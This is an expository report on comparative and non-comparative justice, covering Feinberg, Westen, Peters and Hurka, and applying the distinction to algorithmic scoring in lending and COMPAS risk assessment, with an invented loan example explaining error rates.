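# Comparative and non-comparative justice as standards for algorithmic decisions

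## The two principles and how an algorithm decides about a person

Comparative justice and non-comparative justice are two principles for judging how a person or an institution treats someone. Under comparative justice, what a person is due depends on how others fare, so relevantly similar cases should get the same treatment and relevantly different cases different treatment. Under non-comparative justice, what a person is due depends only on their own conduct, merits or rights. Both principles start from the definition of justice as the constant will to give each person their due. David Miller, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice*, traces this definition to the Institutes of Justinian, a sixth-century codification of Roman law. In 1974 the philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished the two ways of working out what a person is due. Since about 2020, philosophers, computer scientists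 and sociologists have applied his distinction to algorithmic decisions, in which a computed score or classification settles or guides what happens to a person.

### Two complaints about a mark

Suppose a teacher hands back an exam and two students complain. The first says, "She got a better mark for the same answer." This is a comparative complaint. To check it, the teacher has to compare the two scripts but doesn't need to know whether the answer is correct. Even if the answer is wrong, the complaint stands if one student received a point for it and the other didn't. The second student says, "My answer was right." This is a non-comparative complaint, and the teacher can check it with that student's script and a marking scheme. If the whole class lost a point for the same correct answer, every student has a non-comparative complaint but no comparative one.

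One way to tell the complaints apart is to imagine changing only what the other person got. *Discrimination is a Comparative Injustice*, a reply to the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, uses the example of a white applicant who complains that a university rejected him and admitted a minority applicant with the same qualifications. Without the disadvantage relative to the other applicant, "the complaint evaporates". Similarly, the teacher could answer the first student's complaint by lowering the other student's mark. But changing anyone else's mark would not answer the complaint of the student whose answer was right.

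Miller illustrates the contrast with a pie. To know how large a slice John is due, one normally has to know how many other people have a claim to the pie and what the sharing rule is. But if somebody has already promised John the whole pie, facts about John are enough. The two principles can also conflict. Miller's example is a case where several candidates are about equally deserving of an academic honour, but there are fewer honours than candidates. Honouring only some of them is a comparative injustice to the rest, while honouring none gives every candidate less than they deserve.

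Desert, meaning what a person deserves because of what they have done or what they are like, can be comparative or non-comparative. A claim of desert says that someone deserves a certain treatment because of a certain feature, and either the feature or the treatment can involve a comparison. Whether someone is the best student in a graduating class depends on the other students, and calculating "twice what B is getting" requires knowing what B is getting. A loan applicant might deserve credit for having always paid her debts, or for being among the fifty safest people who applied that month. Both concern her own merits, but her file is enough to check only the first, because the second also depends on the other applicants.

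Napoletano (2021), in *Measurement and desert*, argues that a grade is not the sort of thing a student can deserve. A grade measures a performance, and the student deserves something else for that performance, such as praise or an award. Napoletano compares the student to a sprinter who runs 100 metres in 10.47 seconds and comes second. She deserves the second-place ribbon, but it would be odd to say that she deserves the time of 10.47, because the clock only measures how fast she ran. Napoletano extends the argument to credit scores and to scores for the risk of reoffending.

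If the argument is sound, the second student still has a complaint, but on a different ground. Napoletano allows that students may object to inaccurate grades, and suggests in the sprinter case that a careless timekeeper breaches a professional obligation. Non-comparative justice as defined above covers rights as well as merits, so it would include a right to careful marking. For algorithms, the argument is a reason to distinguish the score, which can be accurate or inaccurate, from the loan or release from jail, which a person can deserve or have a right to.

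The same two complaints arise when an algorithm assesses people. In *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023) describe a music school that uses records of past students to help select applicants for a violin programme. A comparative inquiry compares the decisions about different applicants or demographic groups. A non-comparative inquiry examines whether the decision about an applicant respects that applicant's ability to succeed at the violin.

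### The words "fairness" and "justice"

Writers disagree on what to call the two principles. Some use "fairness" only for the comparative principle and "justice" for the non-comparative one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* connects this usage with American constitutional law. The equal protection clause largely governs whether the state treats a person as well as it treats others, while the due process clause largely governs whether it treats the person as it should. On this usage, someone who objects only that an algorithm got her case wrong is not complaining of unfairness.

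The choice can affect more than vocabulary. In *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, Wintein and Heilmann (2024) discuss a debtor, Romeo, who owes 20 to Abram and 60 to Benvolio but has only 40. According to the philosopher John Broome, fairness requires only that people's claims be satisfied in proportion to their strength. Paying 10 to Abram and 30 to Benvolio is then fair, because each gets half of what he is owed. Paying them 5 and 15 is equally fair on this view, even though Romeo keeps 20 that he owes them. Broome accepts that claims ought to be satisfied, but he places that duty outside fairness. Others, including Brad Hooker, reply that fairness also has an "absolute" side, so Romeo is unfair to Abram whenever he pays Abram less than he owes him, whatever he pays Benvolio. Wintein and Heilmann agree with Hooker, and would give the absolute side priority when it conflicts with the proportional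 one.

The meaning of "justice" is no more settled. Vallentyne notes in *Distributive Justice* that people sometimes use the word for the comparative idea alone, which is satisfied if everyone gets the same proportion of what they are due, even if that is only 10 per cent, and sometimes for the demand that people get all of what they are due.

In this report, "justice" covers both principles, and "comparative" or "non-comparative" shows which one is meant. "Fairness" is used in established technical terms, such as "group fairness measure" and "individual fairness", and where a writer's position depends on the word.

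### From a person's record to a decision

The algorithms discussed here work in stages, starting from recorded features of a person. For a loan, these might be income, credit history and how much of their available credit the person already uses. Courts in many parts of the United States use a tool called COMPAS to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. It takes its features from a questionnaire on topics such as prior arrests, employment, housing and substance use.

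The next stage turns the features into a score. In *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan write the ideal score as r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x). X is the person's features, Y is 1 if the person has the property of interest (such as repaying) and 0 if not, and r(x) is the probability of that property among people whose features are x. They compare it to a lookup table in which the bank finds the row with the applicant's features and reads off how often people in that row repaid. A bank cannot fill in such a table directly because the number of possible rows grows exponentially with the number of features, so most rows would hold few or no past customers. Instead, it uses supervised learning, fitting a formula to past cases with known outcomes. The formula can also score combinations of features that the records do not contain.

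The last step is usually to turn the score into a decision by applying a threshold. The bank lends if the score is above some number and refuses otherwise. The right number depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose a default costs the bank D, and turning away someone who would have repaid costs it M. For an applicant with score r, lending has an expected cost of (1 − r) × D and refusing has an expected cost of r × M. Lending therefore has the lower expected cost when r is greater than D / (D + M). If the two mistakes are equally costly, the threshold is one half. If a default costs three times as much as a lost customer, the threshold is three quarters, and the bank will refuse an applicant with a 70 per cent chance of repaying. This calculation includes only the bank's costs, unless somebody decides to add what a refusal costs the applicant.

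Some institutions rank people by score and select as many from the top as they have places or money for. An applicant's result then depends on who else applied, whereas under a fixed threshold it does not.

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, usefully separates the prediction from the decision. In Hedden's view, a predictive algorithm might be perfectly fair even if people use its predictions for unfair or even nefarious ends. A lender could respond to the same score by refusing a loan, offering a smaller one, or offering advice on budgeting.

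The separation also matters when someone makes the second student's complaint to a bank. Her answer was already right or wrong when she wrote it. Some algorithms judge facts that are settled in the same way, as when facial recognition checks whether the person holding a phone is its owner. A bank's algorithm, however, predicts whether an applicant will repay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on algorithmic fairness explains that a score of 0.7 may be accurate if seven in ten of the people who receive it turn out as predicted. An applicant who says "I would have repaid" may therefore be right about herself without having shown that the score was inaccurate. She can say that the decision was wrong in her case, but whether that is an injustice is harder to settle than whether a correct exam answer should get its point.

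### The loan example

In an invented example, two groups, A and B, each have 100 loan applicants. In group A, 60 would repay and 40 would default, while in group B, 30 would repay and 70 would default. "Positive" means predicted to repay, and the bank lends to everyone its algorithm labels positive. No real bank knows how many applicants in each group would repay, because it never learns whether those it refused would have done so.

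The base rate is the share of a group that has the predicted property. It is 60 per cent in A and 30 per cent in B, and it describes the applicants before the algorithm assesses them.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how an algorithm treats them. A bank that refused everyone in group B would be right in 70 cases out of 100, and would have turned away every person in the group who would have repaid. For this reason people who study such algorithms count the two kinds of mistake separately. Suppose that the bank's algorithm gives these results:

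| Group | Would repay, approved | Would repay, refused | Would default, approved | Would default, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 | 12 | 8 | 32 |
| B | 24 | 6 | 14 | 56 |

The false positive rate is the share of people without the predicted property whom the algorithm predicts to have it. Here, the people without the property are those who would default. The algorithm approves 8 of the 40 in group A and 14 of the 70 in group B, so the rate is 20 per cent in both. The false negative rate is the share of people with the property whom the algorithm predicts to lack it. The algorithm refuses 12 of the 60 people in A who would repay and 6 of the 30 in B, so this rate is also 20 per cent in both.

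The denominator of the false positive rate is the number of people who would in fact default, not the number whom the bank approved. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan define the rate this way, as does Hedden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on algorithmic fairness instead divides by everyone "predicted to have the trait". In the loan example, the two groups have equal false positive rates, but dividing this way would give about 14 per cent for group A (8 out of 56) and about 37 per cent for group B (14 out of 38).

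Those percentages give the share of approved applicants who default, not the false positive rate. A lender reviewing its existing loans would want to know that share. Subtracting it from 100 gives the positive predictive value, the share of approved applicants who repay, which is about 86 per cent in A and 63 per cent in B. Critics of COMPAS accused it of unequal error rates, and its defenders answered that its scores were equally predictive for black and white defendants. If false positive rates were calculated as a share of all positive predictions, equal false positive rates and equal positive predictive values would be the same requirement, and much of that dispute would make no sense.

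Whether a false positive or a false negative hurts the person depends on what "positive" stands for. In the loan example, the people with a grievance are mostly the false negatives, the 12 in A and the 6 in B who would have repaid but were refused loans. A false positive gets the money, though defaulting may harm the borrower too. With COMPAS, a positive prediction means that the defendant will reoffend, so a false positive may stay in jail over a crime he was never going to commit.

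## What Feinberg argued in 1974

Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law and politics, set out the distinction in two works. *Social Philosophy* (1973), an introductory book on freedom, rights and social justice, concentrates on comparative justice when it discusses the distinction. "Noncomparative Justice", a 1974 article in the *Philosophical Review*, deals mainly with non-comparative justice. Wang and Liu (2019) explain in *Comparativity or Immanence* that Feinberg thought comparative justice had already had a good deal of attention and that philosophers broadly agreed about its nature. Wang and Liu also read Feinberg as defending desert in the article against John Rawls's theory of justice, which was then newly influential and gave desert no role in deciding who should have what.

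Older classifications sorted justice by whether it concerned distributing goods, punishing, or exchanging. Feinberg thought these categories overlapped too much to sort acts cleanly. For instance, a court that makes a dishonest shopkeeper repay his customers more than he took is both correcting an exchange and punishing him. Feinberg proposed asking instead whether we can determine what a person is due without reference to other people (non-comparative justice) or only by looking at how the person stands in relation to them (comparative justice).

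He also describes how each kind of claim responds to new information. If we have judged what someone is due from his own rights or deserts, learning about other people might lead us to withhold it, but "no new data can upset our judgement about what is his due" (quoted in Thomas 2012, *Giving Each Person Her Due*). Romeo, the debtor, has 40 and owes 20 to Abram and 60 to Benvolio. Someone who has heard only about the debt to Abram will say that Abram is due 20. Hearing about Benvolio may persuade them that Romeo should give Abram only 10, but it doesn't show that the debt was always 10. With a comparative claim, new information about other people changes what each person is due. If ten people have equal claims to a pie, each is due a tenth, and if an eleventh arrives with the same claim, each is due an eleventh.

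### Sharing, rules and contests

One comparative situation is dividing a limited good or a limited amount of work. Whoever divides it has to consider how much each portion leaves for everyone else. Thomas imagines a civil servant in charge of a welfare programme who decides each case on its own merits and bankrupts the programme after the first thousand claimants. She may have assessed all thousand correctly, but she has misunderstood her job, because the money was for everyone who qualified.

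Another is the application of a general rule, where a judge or administrator has to treat everyone the rule covers in the same way. If a library charges for late books and the librarian lets her friends off, the other borrowers have a comparative complaint, even though none of them had a right to that favour.

In both situations, according to Feinberg, justice requires treating the members of some class equally, and the typical injustice is arbitrary discrimination. Equality may be absolute or proportional, and it may be equality of shares, opportunities or concern. Feinberg says that the right form depends on the nature of the good or burden. Wang and Liu object that some norm has to come first, because nothing in the nature of a good can require anyone to share it equally. They are right about that, but the nature of the good does rule out some forms of equality. Two patients can't each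 have half of a donor kidney, so equality between them can only mean something like an equal chance.

We also need to know which similarities matter. In *Social Philosophy*, Feinberg says this depends on the occasion, our purposes and the internal rules of the "game" we are playing. Suppose two people have the same poor credit history and one of them has a sick child to care for. A bank interested only in repayment may treat them as alike, but a hardship fund should not. Feinberg also counts claims of need as comparative, as an indirect form of equality. The fund gives the parent more because she starts further behind.

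Contests are comparative in a slightly different way. Wang and Liu analyse a 100-metre race in which the fastest runner becomes champion and receives a large prize. The winner's achievement is comparative because she ran faster than the rest. The rule that gives the title to the fastest runner is also comparative, and only one person can hold the title. New information about how the others ran can therefore overturn a judgment about who should have it, for example if a rival turns out to have crossed the line earlier. Other information about them, such as the discovery that the organisers never paid the runner-up, does not affect the winner's claim.

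Thomas argues that a claim to a limited good is not always comparative, using a case from the philosopher John Taurek in which a rescuer can save either one person or five others. Taurek thought that fairness required giving everyone an equal chance, so the rescuer should toss a coin. Thomas replies that this treats the rescuer like a public agency with a stock of chances to hand out. The five merely happen to be in the same place, so they are not a class in the way that the citizens covered by a welfare programme are. Thomas thinks each of the six has a non-comparative claim to rescue, and that the rescuer may save the one. The other five still have their claims, but the rescuer fails to meet them.

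Part of this argument is weak. Thomas dismisses as trivial the idea that the rescuer is sharing out time and resources, because every action uses some of both. But few actions use up what other people need to stay alive. The rescuer's one trip looks very much like a limited good, even if Thomas is right that each person's claim to it doesn't depend on anyone else's.

### Standards in place of other people

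In non-comparative justice, we compare each person in turn with an objective standard, rather than with other people, and judge what they are due by their own merits. Feinberg applies this to cases where we transfer something to a person, ascribe something to them or reward them. He names three forms of non-comparative injustice: unfair punishments and rewards, unfair gradings of merit, and derogatory judgments.

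A court that jails an innocent man treats him unjustly, however it treats other defendants. A company that withholds a bonus an employee has earned also treats that employee unjustly, even if it withholds everyone else's. Feinberg lists wrong grading, such as giving a student no point for a correct answer, as an injustice alongside wrongful punishment, but Napoletano denies that students can deserve grades at all.

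Equal treatment is central to comparative justice but is not part of non-comparative justice. A teacher who correctly applies the same marking scheme to thirty scripts will give equal marks to equally good scripts, without having to aim for equality or check for it.

The word "equal" can obscure whether a standard is comparative. *Disadvantage and Equal Opportunity in Education* (2014) distinguishes a comparative and a non-comparative reading of "equality of opportunity". The comparative reading requires people's opportunities to be equal to one another. The non-comparative reading requires each person's opportunities to reach a standard, and "equality" means only that the standard applies to everyone. If the standard is a real chance to learn to read well by the age of eleven, a school meets it by giving every child that chance, even if some children's opportunities are greater because they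 also have private tutors. If the school gives no child the chance, the children's opportunities may be equal, but the standard is not met for any of them. Checking a child's opportunities against the standard is also a kind of comparison, as the article acknowledges, but not a comparison with other children.

### Unjust judgments

Derogatory judgments are the most unusual item on Feinberg's list. A wrongful punishment takes away someone's money or liberty, and a bad grade usually ends up on a transcript, but a judgment can remain an unspoken thought. By listing it beside the other two, Feinberg allows that a judgment can itself be unjust to a person, even if no one acts on it.

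Ordinary speech gives this some support. Suppose money goes missing from an office and Clara concludes that her colleague Dev took it. She tells nobody and treats him exactly as before. A week later the money turns up behind a cabinet. Clara might well think she had done Dev an injustice, and if he found out, an apology would be natural. His complaint would be non-comparative, because he was due a judgment that fitted his own conduct. It would be no comfort to hear that she had suspected everyone else as well.

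The apology still seems appropriate even though Clara's treatment of Dev did not change. This is a problem for a sceptic who replies that Dev has lost nothing, and that such judgments may be bad only because they tend to lead to bad treatment. A harder suggestion to answer is that we object to a fault in Clara, such as a readiness to think ill of people. If she had good evidence, for instance because the empty cash box was in Dev's drawer, many people would call her conclusion an honest mistake rather than a wrong. So it matters a great deal whether a derogatory judgment is unjust because it is false or because the person who made it was careless.

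The same question arises when nobody acts on an algorithm's output. Suppose a benefits office's software labels some claimants as having lied on their forms, but the office then runs out of staff and investigates nobody. A claimant who told the truth now has an accusation against her in a file that no one opens. On Feinberg's view, she may already have a complaint, because the label is false, plainly derogatory and about her own conduct. Hedden separated prediction from decision to show that a fair prediction can be used unfairly. If Feinberg is right, an output can also be unjust without being used at all.

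A risk score is a less clear case than an accusation of lying, partly because it may not be derogatory. Predicting that a borrower will default because her employer is about to close doesn't criticise her, but predicting it because she doesn't take debts seriously does. A score alone doesn't include a reason, so how far it disparages her depends on what people take it to mean. A prediction that someone will commit a crime is more clearly derogatory, since it attributes a future wrong to them.

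A score may not be false of the person, either, since a score of 0.7 can be accurate even for the three people in ten who do not turn out as predicted. But a label such as "will default" is false if the person would have repaid. In the loan example, the algorithm gave that label to 18 people across the two groups who would have repaid. If the bank had set aside the results and lent to everyone, those 18 would have lost nothing, but their labels would still have been false.

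Software that adds up points for late payments has no opinion of anybody. So if a judgment wrongs a person because of the attitude behind it, the complaint has to be against people, such as an analyst who reads the label and believes it, or managers who decide to keep a list of supposed liars. Nobody needs to believe a false entry in someone's record if the entry alone is enough to wrong them.

If every false label were unjust, all 18 labels would be unjust. A bank could then avoid injustice only by making no mistakes or by no longer assigning such labels, which seems too strict for a forecast. More plausibly, the bank wrongs an applicant when it fails to correct a label even though it has the information to do so or could easily get it. This version still allows criticism of an unused score, but only of how the bank arrived at it.

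People can also make comparative complaints about scores that no one has used. Suppose two applicants have identical records, but a typing error gives one a repayment score of 0.4 and the other 0.7. The applicant with 0.4 can object to the difference before anyone has made a lending decision.

### Breaching one principle or both

An act can breach either principle alone or both together. Suppose a law lets officers set the fine for illegal parking anywhere between 50 and 100, and two drivers, Ana and Boris, do not differ in any relevant way.

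| How they parked | Ana's fine | Boris's fine | Comparative justice | Non-comparative justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both illegally | 50 | 50 | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Both illegally | 100 | 50 | Breached | Satisfied |
| Both legally | 50 | 50 | Satisfied | Breached |
| Both legally | 50 | None | Breached | Breached |

Suppose Ana and Boris both park illegally, and she is fined 100 while he is fined 50. Each fine is an amount the offence allows, but Ana pays twice as much for the same offence. If both park legally and both are fined, neither can complain that the other was treated better, but neither should have been fined at all. If both park legally and only Ana is fined, she can complain both that she should not have been fined and that Boris was treated better. The officer could remove the second, comparative complaint by fining Boris too, but would then have wronged two people instead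 of one.

The case where Ana pays 100 depends on the law allowing a range of acceptable fines. If illegal parking deserves a fine of exactly 50, hers is too high whatever Boris pays, and the case violates both principles. Philosophers disagree about whether every comparative injustice also involves a non-comparative one in this way.

### Objections to the dividing line

Feinberg granted in the 1974 article that the two kinds of justice often intertwine in practice. Other philosophers have questioned the distinction itself. *Disadvantage and Equal Opportunity in Education* notes that Feinberg's descriptions of it differ slightly and raise some concerns. It refers readers to Phillip Montague's *Comparative and Non-Comparative Justice* (1980) and Joshua Hoffman's *A New Theory of Comparative and Noncomparative Justice* (1993) for these concerns.

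Under Feinberg's definition, a claim is comparative if it depends on the person's relations to others. Read literally, this is too broad. John's claim to a pie that somebody promised him depends on his relation to the person who made the promise, and Abram's claim to 20 depends on his relation to Romeo, yet both are standard non-comparative claims. The remark about new information avoids this problem because it concerns "other parties", which excludes the person who owes the debt or made the promise. The definition could be repaired in the same way, so that a claim is comparative only if it depends on other people who have claims or receive treatment of their own.

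Contests are still awkward after this repair, because the winner's claim depends on how the other runners performed but not on what they received. Wang and Liu report that the philosopher Samuel Scheffler reads Feinberg as treating outperforming one's rivals as a fact about the winner, which leaves her claim "individualistic". But establishing this fact requires looking at the rivals, so the claim is comparative on Feinberg's own definition. The winner's claim rests on a comparison of performances, whereas the borrower who resents the librarian's favours is comparing treatment.

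According to Wang and Liu, Hoffman objects that every basic, formal kind of justice includes both a comparative and a non-comparative type. If so, it is a mistake to classify punishment as only non-comparative and sharing as only comparative. The example of punishment supports Hoffman's objection. Feinberg lists it as non-comparative, but a thief who gets a far heavier sentence than another thief for the same theft also has a comparative complaint.

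The rescue case also supports Hoffman. Thomas argues that saving the five solely because they form a group discriminates against the one for an irrelevant reason, and classes this as a non-comparative injustice. Yet he also says that establishing discrimination requires a comparison class, and Feinberg treated arbitrary discrimination as the typical comparative injustice. It would be clearer to say that the person on her own has both a claim to rescue, which she would have even if nobody else were in danger, and a claim not to be passed over for an irrelevant reason, which makes sense only because other people are in danger too.

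Hoffman's point therefore rules out using Feinberg's lists to sort whole situations. It is a weaker objection to the definition, which sorts the grounds on which something is due to a person. A single rescue or criminal sentence can involve both kinds of ground, as Feinberg's remark about intertwining allows.

The wording of a right, like the type of situation, doesn't reliably show whether a claim is comparative. A right not to have one's race considered looks non-comparative because it mentions nobody else. *Discrimination is a Comparative Injustice* argues that it is comparative, like the complaint of the rejected university applicant.

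Wang and Liu also object that an "objective standard" is less independent of other people than it looks, because rules exist for groups and communities decide what counts as a merit. They add that if a rule settles what someone gets, she is entitled to it but does not deserve it. This last point does not count against Feinberg, who speaks of a person's rights or deserts. Wang and Liu are right about where standards come from, but that need not affect how anyone applies them. A teacher can use a marking scheme written for a whole class to mark one script without opening the others, unless the scheme reserves the top mark for the best tenth of the scripts.

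Their example of British peerages is harder to classify. The number of titles is not fixed, so one person's title takes nothing away from anyone else. Still, people will object if this year's new baron has achieved far less than last year's. They may be using last year's baron as evidence of what the standard is. Their complaint is then non-comparative, and they would have to drop the example if it turned out that he had received his title by mistake. Or they may think it unfair that this year's baron was held to a lower standard than last year's. That complaint is comparative, and it would stand even if last year's standard had been too strict.

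## Whether one principle makes the other unnecessary

If the law fixed the fine for illegal parking at 50 and every officer applied it correctly, Ana and Boris would pay the same amount for the same offence without anyone having to compare their fines. If the same holds for justice in general, non-comparative justice entails comparative justice, and an institution that gives each person exactly what they are due needs to do nothing more to satisfy comparative justice.

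### From what each person is due to equal treatment

The argument for this entailment assumes that what a person is due depends on certain features of that person, such as what they did or what somebody promised them. People are relevantly similar if they share those features, so relevantly similar people are due the same treatment. If everyone gets exactly what they are due, relevantly similar people get the same treatment.

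Let x stand for a person's relevant features and d(x) for what someone with those features is due. If Ana's features are x and Boris's are y, Ana gets d(x) and Boris gets d(y). When x and y are the same, so are d(x) and d(y). The argument also covers the other half of the comparative principle, that relevantly different cases should get different treatment. If a difference is relevant only when it changes what a person is due, then people who differ in a relevant way are due different things, so they get different treatment.

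If two relevantly similar people get different treatment, at least one of them has not got what they are due. Comparing cases can therefore reveal mistakes. If two exam scripts give the same answer and only one gets the point, the teacher has made a mistake, although the comparison doesn't show which script she marked wrongly.

Satisfying comparative justice does not guarantee non-comparative justice, because an institution can treat everyone equally badly. Suppose two defendants have committed the same offence, each deserves exactly four years in prison, and the court can impose any whole number of years from one to ten. There are 100 possible pairs of sentences. The two sentences are equal in ten of those pairs, but in nine of the ten, neither defendant gets the four years they deserve.

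In *Desert*, Thomas Hurka finds the same gap in the "holistic" principle, which values a pattern of shares across people. If one person is twice as virtuous as another, any distribution that gives the first twice as much pleasure as the second gets the top score under this principle. Two units and one unit therefore score the same as two thousand and one thousand. To prefer one distribution to the other, we need an "individualistic" principle about how much pleasure suits each person's virtue. So comparative justice cannot replace non-comparative justice, though non-comparative justice might still replace comparative justice.

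### Keeping comparison as a check

Even if giving everyone what they merit entails treating like cases alike, the comparative principle is still worth keeping. Merit is often hard to know and expensive to investigate, and the people who judge it make mistakes or act in bad faith. Comparing cases helps guard against these problems.

Suppose an official who awards small business grants favours his relatives. He can find something to praise in almost any application, so an inspector who reads only his cousin's file may find nothing wrong. If the inspector compares it with a rejected application that has the same turnover and business plan, the official has much more to explain. Comparing two files also takes less work than working out from scratch what the cousin's business deserved.

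Comparison, however, can only catch mistakes that affect similar people differently. If an exam's marking scheme contains a wrong answer, every script will be marked consistently but wrongly. An algorithm that applies one fixed formula always gives identical records the same score, even if the formula is bad. To find its mistakes by comparison, an inspector has to look for people who are alike in the ways that matter but have different records, perhaps because one has moved house more often.

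This defence also makes the comparative principle less important than Feinberg took it to be. On this view, unequal treatment matters only because it is evidence that someone did not get their due. Suppose we know that Ana's fine was correct and that Boris paid too little because of a clerical error. We learn nothing more by comparing the fines, so Ana has no complaint of her own. People who think she still has one must hold that unequal treatment can be unjust in itself.

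### Westen's argument that equality is empty

The legal scholar Peter Westen argued in "The Empty Idea of Equality", a 1982 article in the *Harvard Law Review*, that people should stop appealing to the principle of treating like cases alike because it has no content of its own and causes confusion and logical errors.

Steven Burton, another legal scholar, lays out the main steps of the argument in his response, *Comment On "Empty Ideas"*. No two people are alike in every respect, so if "alike" meant that, the principle of treating like people alike would apply to nobody. Any two people are alike in some respect, so if it meant that, the principle would require treating everybody the same. "Alike" must therefore mean alike in the respects that matter morally. But to know which respects those are, we already need a standard that specifies how to treat people who have certain features. Once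 we have it, we can apply it to each person in turn. Adding that people who meet the same standard should get the same treatment only repeats what the standard requires.

Westen is right that the instruction to treat likes alike decides nothing by itself. A bank and a hardship fund could both follow it and disagree about whether having a sick child makes one applicant relevantly different from another. But a standard can refer to other people, so this doesn't show that comparative justice reduces to non-comparative justice. "Divide the pie equally among everyone with a claim to it" is a standard of what each person is due, and nobody can apply it without counting the claimants. Burton reports that Westen accepts that some rights involve comparing people. Westen argues that even for these rights, the standard rather than the comparison determines how to treat each person. A defender of comparative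 justice can agree and add that some of the correct standards are comparative.

Burton replies that if equality is empty, so are the rules and rights that Westen would put in its place. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects "the freedom of speech". Burton imagines one state that makes it a crime to hang the governor in effigy, and another that makes it a crime to hang any person, governors included. Both kinds of hanging could express a political opinion, and the amendment's words don't settle which, if either, is speech. A court has to decide what "speech" covers and whether to describe the defendant as a protester or a killer before it can apply the rule. Burton thinks courts make these decisions by analogy, asking whether hanging the governor, in effigy or in the flesh, is more like making a speech against the governor or more like hanging one's spouse. Since reasoning by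 analogy relies on treating like cases alike, we must either keep both rules and equality or give up both, which would make legal argument impossible.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that applying a rule takes no judgment. A teacher marking an answer that isn't in the marking scheme will also compare it with the answers that the scheme accepts. But Burton's court compares kinds of act, and hanging an effigy may resemble making a speech whether or not anyone has ever been punished for either. The reply shows that we often need comparisons to work out what a person is due, but it doesn't show that a person can have a complaint because someone else was treated better.

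### Earlier mistakes

Christopher Peters (2000), another legal scholar, attacks that further claim in *Outcomes, Reasons, and Equality*. He defines "prescriptive equality" as the principle that the mere fact of one person's treatment is a reason, though not necessarily a decisive one, to treat an identically situated person the same way. Defined like this, the principle is no longer empty, so a critic has to argue that it is mistaken. *Equality in Law and Philosophy* similarly distinguishes the objection that equality is an empty idea from the objection that it is a real value we should reject.

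Peters adapts an example from Kenneth Simons, who defends comparative rights. A parent gives Emily chocolate cake, then decides this was a mistake because of the fat and sugar. Emily's brother Andy, who is in the same position, now asks for some. The parent might give in to keep the peace or to seem fair. To set such consequences aside, Peters supposes that Emily has left before Andy gets home, and that neither will ever learn what the other had. Anyone who still sees some reason to give Andy cake believes in prescriptive equality. Peters suspects that many people do see one, and thinks they are wrong.

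Kent Greenawalt, whom Peters quotes, points out that the feeling that one should not be treated worse than an equal is deep and strong, at least in Western culture. A parent who gives Andy cake only to spare his feelings is still responding to his sense of injustice. Peters agrees about the feeling but disagrees about how to respond to it, because if the feeling is mistaken, giving in to it teaches Andy that he had a valid complaint.

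The entailment argument can't settle this disagreement because it only covers cases where everyone gets exactly what they are due, and Emily has already had more than that. Once someone has made a mistake, the two principles can support different decisions. Comparative justice, if it has any force of its own, gives the parent a reason to repeat the mistake, while non-comparative justice gives none.

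The cake may be a poor test, since another slice would be bad for Andy. *Discrimination is a Comparative Injustice* has a case with more at stake. Two defendants played identical parts in a crime. The judge sentences the first to three years, then concludes that five would have been right, but the law forbids increasing a sentence once it is imposed. The article argues that the judge could legitimately give the second defendant less than he seems to the judge to deserve, three years, because the first got three. Peters would presumably object that this only repeats an error. Still, it is hard to believe that the judge has no reason at all to avoid giving one man two more years than his partner for the same acts.

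### Too little for everyone

The entailment argument is equally unhelpful when there isn't enough to give everyone their due. Peters discusses eleven shipwreck survivors with equal claims to a place in a lifeboat that can safely hold ten. Peters and Simons agree that the survivors should draw lots, so that each has a ten in eleven chance of a place. Simons regards this as an egalitarian solution. Peters says that each survivor is due that chance independently of the others, because the same considerations apply to each: the boat holds only ten, and it would be unacceptable to let everyone drown. Peters treats the number of survivors as another physical fact about the situation, like the size of the boat.

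But if a twelfth survivor swims up, each person's chance falls to ten in twelve. Each person's claim to a chance is therefore comparative by Feinberg's test, because new information about other people has changed what each is due. Peters can keep the entailment by saying that everyone received the chance they were due, but working out that chance requires a comparative standard.

If people can divide the good, Hurka's individualistic principle does better. It assigns each person an ideal amount of pleasure for their degree of virtue, and the value of their pleasure rises to a peak at that amount and then falls. For someone twice as virtuous, the peak comes at twice the amount and is twice as high. If V(x) is the value of giving the less virtuous person x units, one curve with these features for the more virtuous person is 2V(x/2), which has a slope of V′(x/2). If each extra unit adds less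 value than the one before, the best way to divide a fixed amount is to make the two slopes equal, which gives the more virtuous person twice as much even though the calculation places no value on the ratio itself.

The same calculation works for Romeo's debts. Benvolio's claim is three times as large as Abram's, so his curve is 3V(x/3), and the best division of Romeo's 40 is 10 for Abram and 30 for Benvolio, the same as Broome's. But the result depends heavily on the shape of the curves, and Hurka makes proportionality one of the conditions they must satisfy. A critic could fairly suspect that a comparative ideal guided the choice of shape.

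### When desert fixes only a range

So far, d(x) has been a single outcome. Hurka argues that desert is less exact in criminal punishment. Even if we knew every detail of a crime, he says, we could not believe that it deserved an exact number of years, months and days in prison. At best there is a "vague band" of sentences, none of which is less ideal than the others. Suppose the band for a crime runs from one to two years. A judge who gives one offender one year and an identical offender two has applied the standard faultlessly, since both sentences are deserved, but has still discriminated by treating like cases differently.

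*Discrimination is a Comparative Injustice* describes a similar range, in which any sentence from three to five years respects both the statute and what the offender deserves. Similar people are still due the same thing, a sentence within that range, but it no longer follows that they get the same sentence. Nor do unequal sentences prove that either is wrong.

Non-comparative justice still limits unequal treatment. If everyone gets a sentence within the deserved band, sentences for identical offenders can differ by no more than the band's width. If the band is one year wide, for example, two identical offenders sentenced to one year and four years cannot both have got what they deserve. The narrower the band, the closer non-comparative justice comes to guaranteeing equal treatment.

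One could object to Hurka that there is an exactly deserved sentence but we cannot find it. The entailment would then hold, and at least one of the two unequal sentences would be wrong. An exact but unknown answer is plausible for some questions, such as how much money a thief took. It is much less plausible for the length of a prison term, because it is hard to see what could make 17 months right and 18 months wrong.

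Another response is that once the first offender has received one year, the second is also due one year. This restores a single outcome, but it makes what the second offender is due depend on how the court treated the first, which is what the comparative principle requires.

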